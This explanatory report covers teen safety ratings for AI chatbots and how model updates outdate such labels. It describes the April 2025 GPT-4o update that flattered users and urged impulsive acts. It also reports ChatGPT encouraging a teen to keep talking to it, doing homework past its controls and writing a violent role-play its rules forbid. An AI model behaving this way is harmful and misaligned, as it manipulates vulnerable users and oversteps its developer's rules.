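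ChatGPT also still talked like a friend. When a tester said that other friends thought the tester talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," as it had before the launch.

Before the mental-health tests, three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 prompts warranted a referral to a source of help. The Institute ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

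| Share of ChatGPT's responses that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| contained a question | nearly all | 13% |

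ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, as the Institute's headline said, but it had missed 23 percent before the launch, and the difference is about six prompts. The decline in hotlines is larger and more worrying. Their share fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression and from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm, though it rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use. The missing questions also matter because many had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain.

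These comparisons can't show that the teen features caused the changes. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September. It also did not measure how often its scorers agreed with one another.

The hardest dispute concerns alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. In the mental-health tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. The two sent before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two sent after the launch came within an hour. The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager has just said.

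OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, that alerts start working only once the accounts have been linked for about three hours, and said most of the testing may have finished before then. The Institute checked, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion. It did not say how many were in each group, which matters because the delay could explain missing alerts only in the accounts linked for less than three hours. The accounts that did produce alerts had been in use for weeks, so by themselves they cannot show whether alerts depended on an account's history or on how long it had been linked. Either way, parents had no warning of the delay until OpenAI added it to a help page, which it did only after seeing a draft of the assessment.

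Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports OpenAI's other objections:

- **Age prediction.** OpenAI says it can take up to two weeks to work out that an account registered to an adult belongs to a teenager, and that it adds weaker protections in the meantime. The Institute's test of such accounts ran for seven days. It showed that a self-declared 13-year-old can go a week without the teen version, but not that the switch never happens.
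- **Hotlines.** OpenAI says its own, larger data show that ChatGPT displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the period. Both findings could be true, because a hotline can appear in the wrong conversation. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.
- **Study Hours.** OpenAI says it deliberately let teenagers leave the tutoring mode, after consulting teenagers and education experts.

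OpenAI's objections weaken the findings on alerts and age prediction, but they do little to explain why ChatGPT did all the homework or stopped asking safety questions. Those results came from directly comparing responses to the same prompts.

Neither side appears to have changed its position since October. Common Sense can only advise families, and OpenAI had already rejected that advice in July. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compared keeping teenagers off AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18.

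ChatGPT's successive ratings are also easy to misread as evidence that the product became more dangerous. Common Sense once rated it a "moderate risk" for teenagers, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, and Common Sense Media (2025) raised this to High in October 2025. The 2026 assessment merged that review with a separate one from November 2025, which had already rated ChatGPT's mental-health support Unacceptable, and added harder tests. The Institute itself warns against reading the change in rating as a measure of the product.

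A single grade also hides a difference that matters to families. ChatGPT reliably refused sexual role-play, while its homework controls barely worked, but both are covered by the same "Unacceptable" grade. The eight separate grades help somewhat, but a parent has to open the assessment to find them. Many parents may never look because they don't know their teenagers use chatbots. Common Sense told the US Senate that seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37 percent of their parents knew (Torney, 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*).

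### PG-13 for a chatbot

Meta tried to use a label that parents already understood, the PG-13 film rating. The Instagram settings that drew a legal threat from the Motion Picture Association in October 2025 also applied to Meta's AI assistant and its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. PPC Land's *Instagram adopts PG-13 ratings for teen content moderation* records the original wording, that the AIs should not give teenagers answers that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie".

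*Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the association told Meta to stop linking both its teen accounts and its "AI tools" to the film ratings. The association argued that parents watch a whole film before rating it, whereas Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated filters. Meta replied that it only wanted to help parents understand its policies. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram's Use Of 'PG-13'* called the dispute "silly from the start", on the grounds that a familiar rating was a sensible way to explain a new setting. But parents knew the rating from decades of experience with films, and could not learn from that how Meta's filters worked.

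In December 2025, Meta changed its description of Instagram Teen Accounts from "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Its March 2026 settlement with the Motion Picture Association added a disclaimer that the experience "may not be exactly the same", according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta said the policies themselves were not changing, and in May it announced them for the Asia-Pacific region (Meta, *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings*, 2026).

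Within about three months, Meta replaced the film-based label on its AI characters with an access restriction. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls, according to an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). The assistant stayed available. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta began letting parents see the topics their children raised in its AI app, but not the conversations.

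A film standard can give a chatbot a rough limit for swearing, gore and sexual detail, especially when a teenager asks for a story. Even there, limits based on counting are hard to apply. CARA normally allows one use of the harshest swear word in a PG-13 film, which lasts about two hours, but a conversation can continue for months. Meta doesn't follow the standard closely either. It blocks teenagers' Instagram searches for "alcohol", although characters in PG-13 films often drink.

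The larger difficulty is that a chatbot talks to a particular child, who may act on the answer. A film scene in which a friend fails to notice that a girl is suicidal may do no harm, but a chatbot that misses the same signs may be talking to a real girl at risk. Most of the faults that Common Sense found in ChatGPT, such as omitting a hotline, supplying a finished essay or warmly inviting the user to keep chatting, would pass unnoticed in a PG-13 film, or even a G one.

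When a tester asked ChatGPT to role-play a scene in which a father and daughter are caught in a shooting at a carnival, it wrote the scene in the first person after stating that it would keep the violence non-graphic. A PG-13 film could include such a scene, but OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid the role-play even without graphic detail, because the teenager takes part in the violence instead of watching it.

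### Age ratings in app stores

The label most people see on a chatbot is probably its app store age rating. Apple's current grades, introduced in 2025, are 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+. On Apple's App Store and Google Play, the developer answers a questionnaire about the app, and a set formula turns the answers into a rating.

To set an app's age rating, Apple asks the developer how often various kinds of content appear in it. The developer of a puzzle game can answer by going through the game, but the developer of a chatbot has to estimate, because the answer depends on what people type and how well the safeguards hold. A chatbot's low age rating may therefore reflect its developer's optimism as much as its actual content.

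These age ratings also have limited effect. Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to check users' ages, using identity documents, credit cards, faces or patterns of use, and to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps such as dating services. But chatbots usually also have websites, and anyone can start a conversation with Gemini without a Google account, as Koh (2026) points out in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*.

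The companies' own age limits differ as well. OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and over, while Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 and closes accounts it judges to belong to minors. Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since 2025. Koh warns that if only some chatbots check ages, teenagers will move to the ones that don't.

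### Nutrition labels and impact cards

Other labels describe an AI system without grading it. The software company Omnissa publishes labels that list the type of model, who supplies it, where its data come from and whether customers' data train it. Some hospitals use a similar card from CHAI, an American health-AI coalition. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most such labels have no standard format and no explicit version number, which makes them hard to compare. They propose labels that computers can read, with measures of bias, energy use and the origin of the data. This would help a company's purchasing department, but it would not tell parents how a chatbot responds to a child in distress. (Proposals to label films by how much AI made them concern a different object, since they describe how a film was produced and not what an AI system might do.)

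Few designers seem to have tested whether ordinary people can use these labels. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a short card that lists a system's purpose, its risk level under the European Union's AI Act, its benefits, its risks and what reduces them, and where to report problems. They developed the card with 12 people in three focus groups, then tested it online with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race.

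Each participant received either the card or a full impact assessment report, and wrote an email for or against a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. They also preferred the card, and the general public liked it most.

This is good evidence that a short card works better than a long report for someone who has to read one of them. It is weaker evidence about a label on a shop page, because the participants had a task that made them study the card, while a parent installing an app may look at the label for two seconds. The study also didn't compare the card with a single grade, so it doesn't show which of the two people would understand better.

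Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which people without technical training understood a short description of an AI model better than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. They also cite findings that red reliably makes people perceive more risk, but that people struggle to tell whether orange or yellow is the more serious warning. This would be a problem for the middle of a coloured five-level rating. People who are less comfortable with numbers also understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

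## What happens to a label when the rated system changes?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute repeated its tests because its July results described a product that teenagers no longer used. CARA rarely has this problem, because a film rated PG-13 in 1994 is the same film today, even if the standard for PG-13 has changed.

### One rating for one version

A film rating covers only the version that the raters saw. Under Motion Picture Association rules, CARA may keep a copy and compare it with the released film. Before an appeal, the producer must screen the film for the raters again so they can confirm that the appeals board will watch the same version.

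A distributor who re-edits a film before release can surrender its certificate and get a new rating. Once the public has seen the film, the original rating stands, and CARA will only issue an additional rating for the new version. If the film has played in cinemas and the new version has a different rating, or none, the distributor must withdraw the original from every American cinema and stop advertising it before releasing the new version. The wait must be long enough to prevent confusion, and CARA accepts 90 days. Its chair can allow a shorter wait for good cause, for example if the original played in only a few cinemas. A differently rated version also needs a title that distinguishes it from the original and a notice that its material differs.

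These rules are a small burden on studios, which have few reasons to change a film after finishing it. AI developers keep changing their products after release and do not always announce the changes.

### Retrained models

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each update involved more training, which changed the model's weights, but OpenAI kept the same name.

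One of these updates, in April 2025, made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

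OpenAI began releasing a retrained GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote the model's instructions as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who thought they were using one product, GPT-4o, could have talked to the old model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with new instructions.

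An outside rating body might not have noticed the change. OpenAI expected it to be subtle, so it made no announcement and put little in its release notes. The new version did well on the company's own tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. A rater with similar tests would probably have renewed the old grade.

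### Hidden instructions

Developers also steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users normally don't see it. Developers can change it in minutes, without training the model again.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok then began answering harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI, Grok's developer, as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised and reversed it. It also admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

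xAI had given the same explanation for an earlier incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) notes, and after the second one it published Grok's system prompts. A rule that required a new rating for every new model would have missed both incidents, because xAI had not changed the model. A duty to report changes would not have helped much either, at least at first, since the person who made the May change had avoided xAI's own reviewers.

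### Safeguards and routing

A developer can also change the filters around a model, or the rules for particular accounts, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Teens. Outsiders often can't tell such a change from a change to the model itself. When the answers change, they know that the safeguard grade is out of date, but not whether the capability grade still holds.

Many chatbots also contain more than one model, and software called a router selects which one answers. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at greater length. The automatic switching failed for part of the launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

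That was an accident, but a developer could shift the balance on purpose to save money. Suppose a chatbot sends 20 percent of conversations to a small model that gives dangerous advice 2 percent of the time, and the rest to a large model that does so 0.5 percent of the time. Overall, 0.8 percent of conversations contain dangerous advice. If the developer starts sending 60 percent of conversations to the small model, the figure rises to 1.4 percent, even though neither model has changed.

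### Changes by other people

Other people can change an open-weight model without the original developer's involvement or knowledge. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit the model onto modest hardware, the project removed some specialised parts of the network, stored others at three bits per number, and trained the reduced model to make up for the lost precision. The system also ran inside software that let several agents write and test programs.

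The modified Qwen system scored 87.2 on one contest's public leaderboard and 75.6 on another, the second with a single graphics card. One entry in the second contest switched to a further-trained set of weights six hours into a nine-hour run. Frieder credits the results to many choices in combination, so the scores can't be used to measure the effect of retraining alone. But a label that the Qwen team had put on the original download would not have described the altered weights or the software around them.

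### One model, two scores

Tools and memory can change a system's results more than a new model does. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. An AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time, and it gets 100 percent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

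ARC Prize tests the leading models in two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, uses features the developer built for its own model. OpenAI's features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it grows long.

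*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard and adapter scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude's second score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table. That table doesn't specify the setup, but its figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
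|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On a five-level scale with equal bands of 20 points, Gemini would be at level 3, Astra at level 4 and Claude at level 5 in the standard setup. With the adapters, all three would be at level 5. The top scorer also changes from Claude to Astra.

Even a setting the customer controls can change the grade. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5 percent on "low" to 62.7 percent on "max". With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7 percent.

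ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to measure how well each model does with its developer's own features. It now publishes both scores, and neither is the true one. Developers obviously prefer the higher score, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by advertising the model's 99.9 percent with the adapter. The higher score would also be the right one for a warning about dangerous capabilities, because a criminal will use whatever software works best. A company deciding what to buy needs the score for the setup it will use, which may differ from both of these setups.

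The software can also improve after the label has gone out. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 with a score of 7.8 percent, dated 9 July 2026. Twenty days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its scores tripled when the company turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories. The official setup had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder, and ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup keeps comparisons fair.

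Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), working outside OpenAI, did better still. Their software, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 percent with the same weights. Some of that gain came from using more reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

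A capability label from early July would therefore have been badly wrong within weeks, although the model had not changed. The jump may be unusually large because success in these games depends so heavily on memory, and better memory might add less in a field such as chemistry. Even so, a developer that had promised to report every change to its own product would not have had to report this jump.

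### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

A change in a model's scores is easy to misread. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6 percent correctly and the June version 2.4 percent. Many people took the drop as proof that OpenAI had made the model stupider.

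The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was really checking. The study also found that far fewer of the June version's programs ran without editing, but that version had mostly just added formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study had not shown any loss of capability.

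They were right, but a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have found that it no longer worked. An update like this one would therefore have left a capability label valid but made a behaviour label out of date.

A more recent case shows the same pattern in the opposite direction. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. That is roughly 130,000 numbers out of 800 million. The model's score on a set of 500 competition maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93 percent of the problems, and that the edit reduced this to 33 percent. With its long "thinking" mode switched off, the unedited model already scored between 44 and 52 percent. When Astra edited a Google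 model that seldom looped, the score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent.

The small Qwen model could do the maths all along. A rater who tested only the thinking mode would have graded its capability far too low, and would then have had to explain a sixfold improvement that came mostly from fixing a fault.

### How often would a label be out of date?

Suppose a developer replaces its system every *U* days, and each label takes *L* days to produce after the release. If *L* is less than *U*, each version runs without its own label for its first *L* days, which is *L*/*U* of its time in use. If a label takes 20 days and updates come every 30, that is two thirds of the time. If *L* is at least *U*, no version gets its label before it is replaced.

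Until the new label arrives, the product has either no label or an outdated one that describes an earlier version. An outdated label may still be correct. If one update in ten changes the grade, the product in this example would show a wrong grade about 7 percent of the time (a tenth of the two thirds of the time that its label is outdated). That time would include the weeks after a harmful update, when people most need a warning.

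Twenty days may be optimistic. Common Sense Media published its rating of ChatGPT for Teens 50 days after the launch, even though it had done half the testing beforehand. The dates in ARC Prize's table show roughly how quickly developers now release new versions. The last two columns show what share of the time between two releases the older model would have had no label of its own.

| Older and newer version | Days between them | If a label takes 20 days | If a label takes 50 days |
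|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 84 | 24% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 69 | 29% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 49 | 41% | All of it |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 | 74% | All of it |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 20 | All of it | All of it |

These figures are probably too high in one respect, because developers often keep an older model available for a while after its successor appears. But the table also undercounts changes, because it includes only versions with a new name or number and would leave out Grok's new instructions and the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

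Real updates also come at irregular intervals. If a developer waits 10 days before one update and 50 before the next, the average is still 30. If a label takes 20 days to produce, the first version is replaced before its label is ready, and the second goes without one for 20 days. The product therefore lacks a label for its current version on 30 days out of 60, which is half the time instead of the two thirds expected with regular 30-day updates, but half of the versions are never labelled.

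The film industry avoids the gap by rating each film before release. If an AI rating body did the same, every version would have its own label when it reached the public. But every update would arrive *L* days later, including updates that fix a safety problem.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI could still have restored the previous model at once, because that version would already have had a rating. The new instructions it wrote on the Sunday night would have had to wait for review. Restoring an older version doesn't help with some faults, because the older versions have them too. If someone discovers a wording that defeats the safeguards in all of them, a 20-day review gives attackers 20 more days to use it.

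Developers would probably respond to the delay by combining their changes into fewer, larger updates, which could make faults harder to find. In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but caused trouble in combination.

CARA's 90-day withdrawal rule would suit AI even less. Ninety days is longer than any gap in the table, so a chatbot whose grade changed might have to be withdrawn for three months and be out of date by the time it was available again.

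### The same system, a different conversation

Unlike a film, which is the same for everyone in the cinema, a chatbot can respond differently to each person even if its developer changes nothing. Its answers depend on what each person writes, and most chatbots add some randomness, so even the same question can produce different answers.

Some systems also store information about their users. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made its sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that memory did so in general. A rater who tests a chatbot from a new account won't see how it responds to someone who has confided in it every night for a year, even though the weights, instructions and filters are the same.

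An agent's abilities can change while it works. In a third setup, where GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code, ARC Prize watched it build new tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. By the end of the game it had a small library of software that no test before release could have included.

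## How could a label be kept accurate through updates?

The film industry's rule that every copy must match the one the raters saw would not work for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. Video games, phone apps and medical software also change after being rated or approved, and the bodies that review them have set different rules for which changes need a new review.

### Hidden scenes in two video games

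The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the American games industry founded in 1994, originally rated the crime game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* M, for ages 17 and over. The game discs also held nude figures and a sex mini-game that the developer, Rockstar Games, had disabled but not deleted, so nobody could reach them in ordinary play. Some players then posted a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked this material on PCs, and console owners eventually reached it with special software and cheat codes.

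In 2005 the ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only, for ages 18 and over. This raised the age by only one year, but many national retailers stopped selling the game, much as some cinemas had refused X films. The publisher, Take-Two, put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the FTC. The companies agreed to relabel or recall their existing stock, and offered a patch that players could install to disable Hot Coffee. They later sold an edition without the scenes, which the ESRB rated M.

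The FTC accused both companies of deceiving buyers by advertising the M rating without disclosing that the discs contained material the ESRB had not rated. The settlement required them to check all of a game's content before submitting it for rating, with fines of up to $11,000 for each future violation. GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* reports that they paid no fine for San Andreas itself.

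The ESRB had rated what was on the disc, including scenes Rockstar never meant players to see. An AI rater could likewise grade a dangerous ability that safeguards normally block, since someone may find a way around them. Unlike Rockstar, which could have listed every scene it left on the disc, an AI developer cannot list everything its model has learned.

The second case was *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game. On 3 May 2006 the ESRB (2006) raised its rating from T, for ages 13 and over, to M. The game showed gore in more detail than the ESRB had considered when it first rated the game. The PC version also contained a locked art file that players could use to show topless characters if they installed another player's modification. The ESRB announced that the game's publisher would notify all retailers and issue stickers for unsold boxes.

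The British film and games board left its rating for *Oblivion* at 15. Its spokeswoman told GamesIndustry.biz, in *Oblivion mod prompts ESRB ratings change*, that a recall might be needed if a developer had included content itself and failed to disclose it. The two boards responded differently to the same discovery, although the ESRB also considered the game's gore.

### Added content and online play

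Publishers of boxed games must now tell the ESRB about locked content that could affect the rating, and they risk a fine of up to $1 million if they hide it, according to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*. The raters depend on these disclosures because they do not play the games, some of which last more than 50 hours. At least three raters watch a video from the publisher that includes the most extreme scenes. Testers play many of the games after release to check that the publisher left nothing out.

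Content that a publisher adds to a game later keeps the game's rating unless it is stronger than that rating allows. In that case, the publisher must submit the new content to the ESRB, and it may get its own rating. The ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that if the ESRB finds that a required update does not fit the original rating, it changes the rating of the whole game. AI labels could also treat optional and required updates differently. An optional companion mode could have its own grade, while a new model that every user receives would change the chatbot's grade.

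The ESRB does not rate what players say or show to each other online. An older notice, "Game Experience May Change During Online Play", warned buyers that player-made content was unrated, according to an ESRB information sheet. The current notice is "Users Interact", and another, "Unrestricted Internet", covers products that let people browse the web. The ESRB's *Ratings Guide* states that these notices do not affect the age rating.

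European boards now give online features more weight. According to TechSpot's *ESRB won't adopt Europe's stricter loot box rating*, they were due to stop giving all-ages ratings to games with loot boxes (random prizes that players can often buy) and similar features from June 2026, and the ESRB had no plans to do the same.

The unrated part of a game adds to something the raters have seen, but almost everything a chatbot's user reads is new. A label that graded the chatbot's menus and added "Conversations Not Rated" would be accurate but almost useless to a parent. The ESRB publishes criteria for apps that are not games, including social media and streaming services, but none for chatbots.

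### How app stores update ratings

Google Play and several other stores use a system run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the ESRB and other rating bodies set up. A developer answers one questionnaire and receives ratings for every region. Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games and the ads served on both* requires developers to complete a new questionnaire for any update that would change an answer. The rating bodies can overrule the resulting ratings, and IARC sends corrections to the stores electronically.

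This process almost eliminates the wait for a new label, because it relies on the developer's answers and nobody has to test the app first. Google can remove an app whose developer has misrepresented it. The ESRB once said that it tested every game rated this way shortly after release, but it now says only that the system enables it to test them.

Google's rule also leaves a gap for chatbots. It applies to app updates, but a developer can replace the model or rewrite its instructions on company servers without updating the app.

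Apple uses its own questionnaire to rate apps. When it changed its age categories in July 2025, it recalculated the ratings of all existing apps from their developers' old answers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025). It then gave developers until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions, and told them to account for chatbot features. 9to5Mac reported that after that date Apple would block updates from developers who had not answered. The block gives developers a strong reason to answer, but it could also delay an update that fixes a safety fault.

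Apple's change also shows that a scale can have versions. Under Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*, an app that lets people browse the whole web is rated 16+ on current operating systems and 17+ on older ones, so two children with different phones can see different ratings for the same app.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. A company applying to sell a device that contains AI can include a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application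 for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the version before. A version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals immediately. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan covers only strokes.

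The FDA first issued this guidance in final form in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

An AI rating body could approve routine changes in the same way. A chatbot's developer might be allowed to adjust its tone or replace a filter, as long as the new version passed an agreed set of tests. This would remove much of the delay of reviewing every update. But the stroke software performs one task, so its makers know what to measure. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and an advance plan based on the same tests would have let that update through.

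### When is a modified model a new one?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so regulators need to know when a modified model gets a new provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat changes by the original developer differently from changes by anyone else.

A model counts as the same model whatever its original developer does to it after starting the main training run. By this reading, the flattering version of GPT-4o was not a new model. The developer must still keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life. The documentation goes mainly to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model, so it does not work as a public label.

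An outsider who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

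This threshold is very high. The Commission notes that training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), an outsider would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to pass the threshold. Retraining on 10 million tokens can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and it would use less than a millionth of the original compute. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test.

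The guidelines call the threshold only "indicative", so a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous could arguably make the modifier a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

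California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closer to a trigger for a public label. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

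Neither the California law nor the Commission's compute test was designed to show parents when a chatbot's rating is out of date. The law does not define "substantially modified", so a developer could reasonably publish a report for a retrained model with new abilities but not for a new set of instructions, even though the instructions might change the chatbot's behaviour more. The compute test is easier to apply, but it does not cover changes that need little training.

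### Six ways to keep an AI label current

The simplest remedy is to state on the label exactly what the raters tested, such as "Model 4.2, web search off, 1 May". A developer could also identify the whole system with a short code computed from its weights, instructions and filters. The code would change whenever any of these did, so it would reveal every difference from the tested version, provided the developer reported it honestly. It would not show whether a difference mattered, and people would soon ignore it if it changed every day. Wasi and colleagues compare their proposed machine-readable labels to the lists of components that already accompany some software. A school's computers could check such a label automatically, so teachers would not have to, though the developer would pay for the record-keeping.

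**Expiry dates** require a product to be retested after a set time, whether or not anyone reports a change. Retests also catch changes outside the product, such as a new method of defeating its safeguards or the outside software that raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a label lasts 90 days and a change comes at a random moment, the label will be out of date for 45 days on average. Shorter terms reduce this delay but require more tests, many of them on products that have not changed. Large companies can afford these tests more easily than small ones.

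If products are re-rated after defined changes, the money is spent on those that have changed. These changes might include retraining, new tools, weaker filters and opening the product to children. Under a different part of the EU's guidelines, a developer that has convinced the Commission that its very large model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. An AI label could likewise list the facts on which its grade depends, for example that the chatbot cannot browse the web.

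A list of changes works only if people inside the company follow it, and whoever altered Grok's instructions ignored even xAI's own rules. Developers might also split a large change into several that each fall below the threshold, unless the rules require counting them together. Developers would pay for the reviews, and their users would wait longer for improvements if each review came before release.

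Continuous sampling could catch unreported changes much sooner. Testers would open ordinary accounts and talk to the live product every day. If they held 1,000 conversations a day with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 0.8 percent of them, they would expect eight bad answers a day, with a normal range of about 3 to 14. If the true rate rose to 1.4 percent, they would expect 14, which on a single day might be chance. But over a week, the expected number would rise from 56 to 98, well above the normal weekly range of about 41 to 71.

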